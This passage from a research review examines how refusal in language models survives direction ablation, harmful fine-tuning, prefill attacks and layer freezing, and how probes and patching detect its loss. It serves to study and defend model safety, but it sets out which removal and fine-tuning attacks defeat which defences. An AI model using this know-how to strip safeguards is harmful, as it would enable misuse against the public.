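| Gemma 7B | 28.7% → 92.8% | 5.1% → 44.2% | 5.2% → 18.8% |

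The models in the middle column are a control, trained on the same refusals without the subtraction. Removing the direction still broke their refusals, so more refusal data alone doesn't explain the robustness of the ReFAT models. The ReFAT models' scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within a point of the original models' scores.

Removing the direction still had some effect, particularly on Mistral and Gemma. Even when the ReFAT version of Llama 3 kept refusing, the removal changed how its answers began. When asked how to steal someone's identity, it started in the same jokey tone as the original model's compliant answer and then declined. The remaining refusal mechanism could evidently act after the first few words. Yu and colleagues did not identify that mechanism or count the directions it uses.

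*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method called DeepRefusal. During training, it removes the direction at random layers and token positions, and teaches the model to recover from a harmful opening to its answer. In the paper's tests on Llama 3 8B, a single direction computed in advance gave a better balance of safety and ability than separate directions for each layer or directions recomputed during training. Removing the direction too rarely left the model undertrained against attacks, while removing it too often made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

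### Removing a growing set of directions

Both methods remove one direction at a time. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that this only hardens the existing refusal mechanism, and that a safe model should have several independent ones. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks. Ordinary chat models are fail-open, since removing one direction is often enough to make them comply.

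Their method has ten rounds. Each round, they first search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the gradient-descent method of Wollschläger and colleagues. Then they train the model to refuse harmful requests while they remove every direction found so far, at all layers and token positions. On harmless requests, they remove nothing and penalize the model for departing from its original answers.

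Removing several directions together takes some care when they are not perpendicular. Take *h* = (3, 1, 2) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The components of *h* along them are 3 and 2.6. Subtracting both components at once gives (−1.56, −1.08, 2), which still has a component along each direction, because the two subtractions overlap. Coalson and Hong therefore first find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. If these are the columns of a matrix *Q*, the edited activation is

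*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

Here the space is the plane of the first two coordinates, so *h*′ = (0, 0, 2), which contains none of either direction.

#### Why the whole list matters

For comparison, Coalson and Hong trained a version of Llama 3 8B while removing only the newest direction in each round. They then tested this model and the one trained with the full method by removing the ten directions found during training, one at a time without restoring any. With all ten removed, the attack success rate was 1% for the model trained with the full method and 97% for the comparison model.

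The difference arises because a model can keep using any direction that training doesn't remove. Suppose a model refuses through direction A. Training with A removed forces it to develop another route, B. If the next round removes only B, the model can refuse through A again, so training doesn't push it to develop a third route. Coalson and Hong suspect that refusal then concentrates in a few directions. If the next round removes both A and B, the model has to develop a third route to satisfy the training objective.

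The addition test alone would have shown a much smaller difference between the two models than the cumulative removal test did. Five of the ten directions in each model lowered compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added. Three directions in the fully trained model lowered it below 10%, against one in the comparison model. Finding several directions that can each cause refusal therefore doesn't show that refusal survives their removal.

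The test behind the 1% result removed the same directions that the model had been trained to refuse without. The result shows that training met its objective, but a new search might find a direction that the training missed.

#### Inside the fail-closed model

The first five of the trained model's ten refusal directions are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Their average cosine similarities with the activations were 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. The last five were close to zero on both. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds produced refusal mechanisms that a linear direction doesn't capture, such as nonlinear ones. The model keeps refusing when all ten directions are removed, so at least part of what makes it robust is still unidentified.

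The GCG jailbreak, which optimizes a suffix, reduced each of the first five directions by 10% to 15%. Two other jailbreaks reduced the first two directions by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%, so an attack that strongly suppressed one direction still left others active.

### Comparing the defences

Coalson and Hong also removed single directions from four models, with and without each of several defences. They tried two edits, one removing the difference in means and the other removing a direction found by gradient descent. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, along with compliance on 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

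| Version of Llama 3 8B | Attack success, difference in means removed | Attack success, optimized direction removed | Compliance with harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Adversarial changes to input embeddings | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Adversarial changes to later activations | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
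| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

Two of the defences matched the fail-closed model's robustness without removing a refusal direction during training. But they also refused most of the harmless lookalikes, so their robustness may come from a general tendency to refuse. The fail-closed model is a better positive control because it kept refusing harmful prompts after both edits and still answered most of the lookalikes. This advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, where the fail-closed model's compliance with the lookalikes fell from 100% to 76%.

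Removing the optimized direction broke refusal on 17% of prompts in the fail-closed Llama, far more than removing all ten training directions together. If Coalson and Hong computed this direction from the finished model, their training missed a usable weak point. They report no test that removes several newly found directions at once, which someone determined to disable refusal would naturally try next.

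DeepRefusal represents the single-direction defences in this comparison. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its published results. Comparing the numbers across papers would be misleading because Yu and colleagues used a different test from Coalson and Hong. Yu and colleagues reset the component to its average for harmless prompts instead of zero, and averaged the verdicts of three judges. The undefended Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 53.3% after removal in their test and 92.0% in Coalson and Hong's.

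Fail-closed training also helped against a different internal edit, in which Coalson and Hong switched off neurons that seemed important for safety but not for general ability. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85% while losing less than 8% in accuracy on harmless tasks. The trained models lost about 19% before any of them reached that rate. This larger loss is consistent with safety being less separable from general ability in the trained models.

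### Spreading refusal over more tokens

Extended-refusal training fine-tunes a model on longer refusals so that the signal to refuse is spread over many tokens of the answer. According to Young's review of defences, abliteration lowered refusal by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

A refusal signal spread over many tokens or many layers could still lie along a single direction and disappear after complete ablation. The method might work because the standard estimate of the direction comes from activations before the answer begins. An edit based on that estimate could change the opening words but miss a signal that appears later. This would resemble the ReFAT model that began playfully and then declined, but the two methods may have different mechanisms.

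The earlier OLMo 2 experiment with varied refusal openings gives more direct evidence about the opening words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that the training loss on the first token of the refusal largely explained the refusal direction that emerged. When most refusals begin with the same few words, many training examples push the model towards the same first token, and their gradients (the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss) tend to point the same way.

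Labunets measured this concentration by the stable rank, which is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are a matrix's singular values, its strengths along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. Four gradients that all equal (1, 0) have singular values of 2 and 0, so the stable rank is 1. If two of them are (0, 1) instead, both singular values are √2, and the stable rank is 2. More varied openings could raise the stable rank of the gradients as well as of the activation changes, which may be why removal became less effective.

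This result matters for safety pretraining because it concerns how refusals are worded, not when the model sees them. A large pretraining corpus in which every refusal opened with the same phrase might produce a direction that is just as easy to remove. The SafeLM recipe varied the speakers' names and roles in its refusal dialogues, but that doesn't guarantee that the refusals begin differently. The experiment covers one small model and synthetic fine-tuning data, so it supports a possible explanation for robust refusal more than a general rule.

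### Robust refusal can stay concentrated

Other adversarial training seems to strengthen refusal without spreading it out. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines versions of Llama 2 7B. In latent adversarial training, an optimization procedure searches for changes to the activations that would make the model comply, and the model learns to refuse despite them. Unlike ReFAT, the procedure does not specify which direction to change.

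The researchers took pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted one activation from the other, and analysed how the differences varied. Refusal had become more concentrated in the adversarially trained model, where two perpendicular components explained about 75% of the variance, a much larger share than in models with ordinary safety training or adversarial training on the input embeddings.

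Coalson and Hong's results suggest that this concentration doesn't always make refusal easy to remove. They tested a Llama 2 7B with latent adversarial training, though not necessarily the same copy. Removing the difference in means raised its attack success rate to 7.0%, compared with 66.5% in the original model. But the adversarially trained model also complied with only 10% of the harmless lookalikes, so its tendency to refuse may have been too strong for one edit to overcome.

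Young describes a study by Lan and colleagues (2026) in which adversarial safety training moved one 7-billion-parameter model's refusal representation to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. This is the clearest result against the idea that robustness requires a wider representation.

Such a shift could defeat some edits and not others. Suppose later layers read the refusal signal at layer 15 before training and at layer 8 after it. An edit that starts at layer 12 would then come too late, even though refusal still depends on one direction. Subtracting the right direction at every layer would still work. Anyone comparing a robust model with an ordinary one therefore has to search all the layers again, because the right layer may have changed. The result comes from one model, so it is unclear how common this shift is.

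### Training against probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to make models harmless without teaching them to refuse. The researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had already removed, and Mistral 7B, whose developers had never trained it to refuse. While each model wrote an answer, a probe scored its activations for harmfulness. The researchers used these scores as the training signal, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

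When the researchers left the probe unchanged, the model's activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model still gave harmful answers. Updating the probe after each training step reduced the harm substantially. They tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 nonlinear ones, and also retrained the probes from scratch after every step.

Removing refusal directions from these models had varied effects. The table gives the average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, of answers to 40 harmful requests before and after removal.

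| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One probe, unchanged | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| One probe, updated | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| One probe, retrained from scratch | 0.12 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.42 |
| 16 probes, unchanged | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.05 → 0.12 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| 16 probes, retrained from scratch | 0.16 → 0.38 | 0.38 → 0.36 |
| Ordinary chat model | – | 0.09 → 0.76 |

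After the direction was removed, the models with updated probes changed little, but the ordinary Llama chat model became far more harmful. Three of the four models with retrained probes fell in between. A low harmfulness score after removal matters more than a small change, because models that were already harmful, such as those trained with unchanged probes, had little safety to lose.

After the direction was removed, the selected models with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers. More often, they changed the subject, gave an answer with no usable instructions, or produced broken text. One answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, taking "bomb" to mean delicious.

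This also makes the removal test less demanding than it appears. The editing tool tried many versions of the edit and kept the one that left the fewest refusals. If a model almost never refuses, the refusal counts barely differ between versions, so they are a poor guide to which edit works best. A search that selected for harmful answers might have been more successful, but the study did not include one.

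### Surviving removal and surviving fine-tuning

The same study then fine-tuned four of the probe-trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The version with 16 updated probes, which had barely changed under direction removal, went from a harmfulness score of 0.09 to 0.83. The version with one retrained probe went from 0.08 to 0.91. The ordinary chat model received the same training and scored 0.12, almost exactly where it had started. (A newer version of the judge scored this test, which may partly explain why the starting scores differ from those in the table.)

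The ordinary chat model and the model with 16 updated probes therefore had opposite weaknesses, and neither could be ranked as more robust overall. The chat model lost its safety when the direction was removed but kept it through harmless fine-tuning, while the probe-trained model withstood removal but lost its safety to fine-tuning. The chat model's resistance to fine-tuning was also limited, since its score reached 0.86 when a fifth of the fine-tuning conversations were harmful.

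The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrode the small update that had made the probe-trained models safe. Those models also started from a Llama model that had already stopped refusing, so they had no earlier refusal behaviour beneath that update. Training the intact chat model against probes would show whether the weakness comes from the method or from this starting point.

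A model that keeps refusing after the direction is removed can still comply when given the start of a harmful answer. When Coalson and Hong supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of such an answer, their fail-closed Llama 3 8B complied on 83.5% to 87.5% of prompts. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, which they had trained with the same method.

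Conversely, Young notes that defences built against fine-tuning can still fail when the refusal direction is removed. SafeLM's resistance to fine-tuning on mathematics is therefore weak evidence of whether its refusals would survive complete removal of that direction.

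## Probes and activation patching before and after fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning can bring a model's refusal rate close to zero, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or still does but no longer refuses the harmful ones. To find out, researchers apply probes to the activations before and after fine-tuning. They also use activation patching, copying activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one to see whether refusal returns.

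If either measurement predicted how well refusal survives fine-tuning, developers could use it to test a model before release. The results so far are discouraging. Probes separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in models that rarely refuse as in models that usually do, and protecting the layers where patching restores refusal does not reliably preserve refusal.

### Frozen and retrained probes

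Researchers fit a probe to the original model's activations, freeze it, and apply it to the fine-tuned model to test whether the signal is still in the same place. They also retrain the probe on the fine-tuned model's activations to test whether the information is still present at all.

A frozen probe can fail after fine-tuning even when a retrained one succeeds. Suppose harmful prompts initially have activations of (2, 0), harmless ones have (−2, 0), and the probe has weights (1, 0). If fine-tuning moves the harmful prompts to (0, 2) and the harmless ones to (0, −2), the frozen probe gives every prompt a score of 0, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. A retrained probe with weights (0, 1) still separates them perfectly. But any later layer that relied on the first entry no longer receives this information, so the retrained probe's success doesn't mean that the model can still use it.

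The AUROC of a frozen probe can also mislead. Suppose the probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 2 and 3 and two harmless ones scores of −3 and −2, with a threshold of 0. Its AUROC is 1 and accuracy is 100%. Fine-tuning then lowers every score by 4, so the harmful prompts score −2 and −1 and the harmless ones −7 and −6. The harmful prompts still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUROC stays at 1. But all four scores are now below the threshold, so accuracy falls to 50%. If the model refused only when this score was above 0, it would comply with all four prompts.

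Retrained probes have a different weakness. With few prompts and thousands of entries in each activation, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, demonstrated this with 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive in China. In Qwen3 8B, a probe reached 100% accuracy on its training prompts even with randomly shuffled labels. Under cross-validation, which scores the probe on prompts left out of its training, shuffled labels gave about 50%, while real labels gave 73% to 100% across eight models. Frank studied political censorship, but the same problem affects probes for harmful requests, so only their scores on held-out prompts are informative.

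### Separation without refusal

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran the most thorough test of frozen probes. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on between 5 and 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They used rank-16 LoRA and three random seeds. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the models refused 0% to 6% of harmful requests, compared with 91% to 100% before.

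The researchers fitted probes at four depths in each original model, using 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. When they applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models, the AUROCs ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across the 72 combinations of model, depth and seed. The probes therefore still tended to score harmful prompts above benign ones in models that had almost stopped refusing.

The original thresholds worked much less well. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%, and it was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 combinations. Accuracy tended to be lower when the scores had moved further (a rank correlation of −0.80), as in the example above. On another set, in which a third of the prompts were benign, accuracy at the original threshold was sometimes only 33% or 34%, the same as if every prompt had been labelled harmless.

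Anyone using such a probe to monitor a model can partly correct for the shift by resetting the probe's threshold. Lee and colleagues did this using only benign prompts, choosing a threshold at which the probe flagged 5% of them. This improved many of the results and worsened a few, with accuracy between 45% and 97%. The correction changes only the probe, so the model still complies with harmful requests.

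#### How much of the separation comes from safety training?

A classifier that saw only the words of each prompt had an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846. The frozen probes beat it in 67 of the 72 combinations, but the comparison favours them because they were scored on the same 400 prompts used to fit them, whereas the word classifier's scores came from cross-validation. In a fairer test on new prompts, using Llama 3.1 8B only, the frozen probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824, barely above the word classifier's 0.813, to 0.942.

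Lee and colleagues also fitted probes to the base versions of three of the models, which had received no safety training. The probes separated the same prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the matching chat models, a difference of at most 0.043 between a base model and its chat version.

Most of the separation therefore exists before post-training. The Llama 3.1 8B base model had an AUROC between 0.915 and 0.944, but Du and colleagues found that it refused only 21% of harmful prompts. A model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt well and still comply with most of the harmful ones. After fine-tuning, a frozen probe may still detect this earlier distinction, even if fine-tuning has removed everything that post-training added.

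#### Other probes after fine-tuning

Retrained probes give the same impression. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, the probes' results were nearly the same at every layer before and after harmful fine-tuning, and late-layer AUROC stayed above 0.97.

They also found a failure that no measurement on the prompt alone could detect. After fine-tuning one of their models, a code model, on another harmful dataset, they estimated the probability that its answer to each of 110 harmful requests would open with a refusal. This probability was at least 0.9 for 32 requests, but for 22 of them the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. It did this for 83 of the 110 requests overall.

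Zhao and colleagues report that their harmfulness signal stayed mostly unchanged as they added more adversarial fine-tuning data. They built a detector, Latent Guard, on this signal, and it withstood the one fine-tuning attack they tried.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes web-navigation agents that stopped refusing harmful tasks after fine-tuning. A harmfulness probe still gave those tasks a positive average score. The highest scores fell on openly harmful phrases such as "hacking tools", so the probe may have been responding to the vocabulary. Adding a prefix to the agent's response raised the probe's score at the final token and made refusal more likely. Information about harmfulness was evidently still available to the agents, but they needed the prefix to act on it.

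### Where patching restores refusal

Unlike a probe, patching tests whether the model responds to a signal. Lee and colleagues ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt. After one chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's whole residual stream with the original model's, then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers. They did this for every token of the answer. Patching after the last layer reproduces the original model's output, so the useful measurement is how many layers earlier patching can restore refusal.

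Refusal returned abruptly as patching moved to later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching after layer 12 (counting from 0) left refusal between 0% and 5%, while patching after layer 15 raised it to between 77% and 91%. The transition depth is the earliest measured layer where patching restores at least half as much refusal as patching the last layer does. On average, it was between 47% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

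The fine-tuned model still refuses when it receives the original model's activations at layer 15, so the fine-tuned layers above it do not destroy refusal by themselves. Patching at layer 12 does not restore refusal, which means the changes above that layer are enough to destroy it. Some of the important damage in this attack therefore lies in layers 13 to 15, although it may interact with changes elsewhere.

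The researchers also checked whether patching had disrupted the model so badly that it refused any request. They used the same harmful requests but copied in activations from a different prompt. Activations from a benign prompt restored refusal in at most 10% of cases. Those from another harmful prompt restored it in about half of cases in the middle layers and 90% to 95% at layer 27. One plausible explanation is that the middle layers still carry details of the particular request, while the late layers mostly carry a general signal to refuse.

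#### Restoring a single direction

Lee and colleagues then found the direction along which the original and fine-tuned activations differed most, and restored the original activations only along that direction.

In OLMo 2 13B, this produced 89% to 100% as much refusal as full patching, so the lost signal was close to one-dimensional. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced at most 39% as much and sometimes none. The Llama result doesn't prove that refusal in that model needs many directions, because the largest difference between two sets of activations may have little to do with refusal.

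Adding back the original refusal direction, estimated separately, didn't work well in Llama either. The best setting restored refusal to 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen2.5 14B, one setting reached 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly benign requests. Fine-tuning may therefore do more than weaken the refusal direction, even in models where removing that direction alone stops refusal.

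### Why freezing the layers fails

The transition depth suggests a defence, though a simple example shows why it can fail. If refusal returns when the model receives the original activations at layer 15, a company that runs a fine-tuning service could freeze every layer up to that point and let customers train only the rest.

Suppose the lower layers give a harmful request a score of 5, and the upper layers refuse if the score is above 2. Fine-tuning can stop the refusal by lowering the score to 0. Copying the original score of 5 back in restores refusal, so patching correctly locates the damage in the lower layers. But if the company freezes those layers, further training can raise the upper layers' threshold to 10, so that the model complies even though the score is still 5.

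Lee and colleagues froze each model up to a layer chosen based on its transition depth and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The ranges in the table cover three seeds. The last column gives the layer where patching restored refusal before and after freezing.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal without freezing | Refusal with freezing | Unsafe answers without freezing | Unsafe answers with freezing | Transition layer |
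|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 15 → 27–28 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0–15 of 32 | 1–6% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 15 → 17 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 15–18 → 18 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–2% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 19 → 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0–1% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 31 → 35–40 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 36–40 → 43 |

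Freezing layers did not preserve refusal in any model. In Llama, freezing the layers where the transition usually occurs moved it up by at least 12 layers, which suggests that training disrupted refusal elsewhere instead. Freezing only layers 0 to 5 left the transition at layer 15.

Freezing did reduce the share of unsafe answers, though. When asked for a program to steal data from a company, for example, one model answered that writing it would be illegal and unethical. This answer gave no help, but it didn't contain any of the phrases the researchers counted as refusals. Answers that were safe without being explicit refusals rose from 7% to 30% of the total, so the refusal rate alone understates how useful the defence is.

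The defence also worked better against a small attack. With five harmful examples, Llama with its lower layers frozen still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 5% without freezing, but the protection had collapsed by 25 examples. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, refusal stayed between 74% and 92%, but with 15 it fell to between 8% and 14%. A fine-tuning service could freeze the lower layers to protect against accidental contamination, but a deliberate attacker could supply more harmful data, and nobody can make people who download the weights keep those layers frozen.

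When only the last layer was trainable, just two of the six models still refused most harmful requests after fine-tuning. OLMo 2 7B refused 66% to 73% and OLMo 2 13B refused 90% to 96%, while the other four refused at most 13%. Some models are therefore harder to attack through the last layer alone, but it is unclear why the OLMo models differ from the others.

Lee and colleagues tested only one harmful dataset and one training objective, and ran the full series of freezing boundaries only on Llama. Their results are still strong evidence that the place where refusal returns is not necessarily the place to defend. They found that a repair that removed the strongest parts of the weight change also failed against an attacker who planned for it.

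### Probes that survive a rotation

Ordinary post-training changes activations too. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two post-trained versions of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

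The probes distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones in XSTest, a benchmark that uses alarming words in both. For example, it includes questions about killing a computer process and about killing a person. Tsatsos also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated between the base model and each successor. It rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

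A simple model shows why a rotation of this size need not do much harm. Seen from a direction at an angle θ to the new one, the gap between the two class averages shrinks by a factor of cos θ. If the classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal size, then

AUROC = Φ(*d* cos θ / √2)

where *d* is the original gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the distilled Llama, a probe fitted to the model itself had an AUROC of 0.930, and the direction had rotated by 35.1°. The formula predicts about 0.89 for the frozen probe, and the actual value was 0.897. The same probe had scored 0.908 on the base model. The net loss was small partly because the distilled model separated the prompts better than its base did.

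Across the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than expected from the angles. Part of the rotation may therefore lie in directions that don't affect the probe. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for prompt length, rotated by comparable amounts, so a 30° rotation under distillation is poor evidence that a model has lost its safety features in particular.

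Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether probes could predict the information that a model would reveal if jailbroken. Probes fitted to base models sometimes worked on the instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning had not erased that knowledge even when the tuned model refused to share it.

The results on instruction-tuned models also suggest that the probes' AUROC may not reflect changes in how often a model refuses. The AUROC changed little between base and instruction-tuned models, although the latter presumably refuse far more often (Tsatsos did not measure refusal). Similarly, the AUROC often stayed high when Lee and colleagues' models lost refusal.

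The probes were also less reliable on different prompts. On XSTest, they beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, but on OR-Bench the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.042, so the probes still ranked prompts about as well, but the threshold had again become less suitable.

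### Dormant safety in reasoning models

If a fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, restoring refusal might take little effort. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that training a model to reason masks its safety mechanisms without removing them.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests in JailbreakBench. The researchers first added a few demonstrations to the prompt, which lowered this to 23% but also reduced accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 92% to 81%. They suspected that reasoning and safety were competing inside the model.

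To test this, they scored each weight's importance by multiplying its absolute value by the strength of its inputs. They then removed the weights that mattered most for reasoning, except those that also mattered for safety data. The rate of harmful answers fell clearly, while removing a random 20% made little difference.

The researchers then used the pruned model as a target for retraining the full model. They trained small LoRA adapters to make the full model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of the pruned model, which was also given a reminder not to produce harmful content. A second objective kept activations on reasoning problems close to their original values. After 300 training steps, the full model gave harmful answers to 1% of the JailbreakBench requests and still solved 91% of the mathematics problems. In a comparable version of Llama, the rate of harmful answers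 fell from 33% to 0%.

These are impressive results for so little training, but "restored" is too strong a word. Li, Si and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek distilled these models from bases that had received no safety post-training. There was therefore no earlier chat model whose refusals the reasoning training could have masked. The models may have learned about refusal during pretraining or from the R1 examples, or most of what they learned may have come from the new adapters.

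OpenThinker-7B is a better test because its developers started from a safety-trained version of Qwen2.5. The method reduced its harmful rate from 43% to 0%. But it worked just as well on models that didn't start from a safety-trained version, so this result cannot show that the original mechanism survived in OpenThinker.

In the pruning experiment, the researchers tested the pruned models on the same two benchmarks they had used to design the pruning. They used AdvBench data to decide which safety-related weights to keep and JailbreakBench results to choose how much to prune. Testing on new harmful requests would give stronger evidence that removing weights specific to reasoning uncovers a general safety mechanism.

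If safety does return easily, someone who wants to restore refusal may be able to do so with little effort, but that doesn't make the released model safe. Refusal is durable only if it survives training by someone who wants to remove it or doesn't care whether it remains.

### Timing safety data during pretraining

Sam and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on whether separation predicts robustness in safety-pretrained models. They introduced the SafeLM ingredients at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text that a filter had rated safe, so the model that never received the ingredients trained on filtered text throughout. They ran the experiment with and without safety tags and gave all the models the same post-training.

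For each model, they fitted new probes to the final-layer activation at the last token of safe and unsafe web text. They trained the probes on 500 examples of each kind and tested them on others. Earlier starts produced higher AUROCs, especially with tags, in both the base and the instruction-tuned models. The first and middle layers followed a similar pattern, with less separation overall.

The effect of the tags is close to what the training objective requires. A transformer scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the model's final activation (after normalization) and a vector for that token. If a model has learned to predict the tag in harmful text, the tag's vector is therefore a linear classifier for harmful text. The probe's labels also came from the same kind of rating that decided which text received tags. High separation shows that the model learned the tagging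 task, but it could learn this task without becoming more likely to refuse a request.

The safety tests gave a different ranking. In these tests, ordinary sampling chooses each token from the model's ten most probable candidates, while SafeBeam uses the predicted tags to discard risky continuations. The table shows which starting point gave the safest results.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
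|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20%, possibly 0% | 0% |
| Optimized jailbreak suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

(For ordinary sampling after mathematics fine-tuning, the main text gives about 20%, while a figure caption gives 0% or 20%.)

Starting the safety data at 0% gave the best separation but not always the most robust model. It was mostly the safest choice with SafeBeam, which makes sense because SafeBeam depends directly on how well the model predicts the tag. Under ordinary sampling, nothing forces the model to use that prediction, and later starts were often safer. Training only on safe text produced the least safe base model, so delaying the safety data helped only up to a point.

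Differences in general ability don't seem to explain the pattern. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the start at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%, compared with 36.1% for the model that never received the safety ingredients. Earlier starts also made the models answer benign requests slightly more often under ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues suggest that early safety data might teach shallow rules before a model has learned enough about language, while later data could build on more stable concepts. They didn't test this explanation. Starting earlier also means seeing more safety data, since the new mixture gets all 600 billion tokens with a start at 0%, 480 billion at 20%, and 240 billion at 60%. The amount of safety data alone can't explain why an intermediate start was often safest, unless too much of it is harmful.

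There may also be only one pretraining run for each condition. The five repetitions behind the reported safety rates are samples from the same model, and each pretraining run took 32 high-end processors about a week. Chang and colleagues found differences between random seeds, so the small differences between starting points could change if someone repeated the pretraining.

### The missing before-and-after experiment

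High separability (AUROC) before fine-tuning is weak evidence that refusal will survive it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, separation largely survived while refusal disappeared. In Sam and colleagues' models, the earliest start produced the cleanest separation but often not the safest behaviour under ordinary sampling.

Nobody appears to have applied frozen probes to a safety-pretrained model before and after fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues compared different models with new probes for each, while Lee and colleagues followed individual models through fine-tuning but did not study safety pretraining. Combining the two designs would show whether safety pretraining keeps the original signal in place or only makes harmful text easier to recognize.

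The models from Sam and colleagues' four pretraining schedules would suit this experiment because they share an architecture, a token budget and post-training. Researchers could fit a probe to each instruction-tuned model, then fine-tune copies of the model on harmless mathematics and on 5 to 100 harmful examples. At every step, they would record the refusal rate, the frozen probe's AUROC and its accuracy at the original threshold. They would also retrain the probe to check whether any lost signal had moved elsewhere, and use a word classifier to measure how much of the separation came from vocabulary.

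A probe trained on prompts labeled harmful or harmless mostly detects a distinction that base models already make. A second probe could separate harmful prompts that the original model refused from harmful prompts that it answered, with both groups matched by topic. If safety pretraining makes refusal more durable, fine-tuning should change the second probe's scores less in a safety-pretrained model than in a model trained only on filtered text, and the safety-pretrained model should keep refusing more of the same prompts.

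## The size and shape of weight differences

Weight differences, unlike probes and patching, do not depend on the prompts that researchers choose. Anyone with the weights from before and after a stage of training can subtract them and measure how much changed and in how many directions. The size of the change is a very poor guide to how durable refusal is, and the number of directions depends heavily on the training method, although one might expect a large change in many directions to make refusal more durable than a small, simple one would. With safety pretraining, there is no earlier version of the model to subtract.

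### Norms, singular values and rank

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The relative Frobenius norm of a weight difference is

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F

where W is the matrix before training. It measures the size of the change as a share of the original. In the earlier example, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) changed by a ΔW with rows (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.2). Their norms are about 5.48 and 0.22, so the relative change is about 4%.

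The singular values describe the shape of the change. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces,

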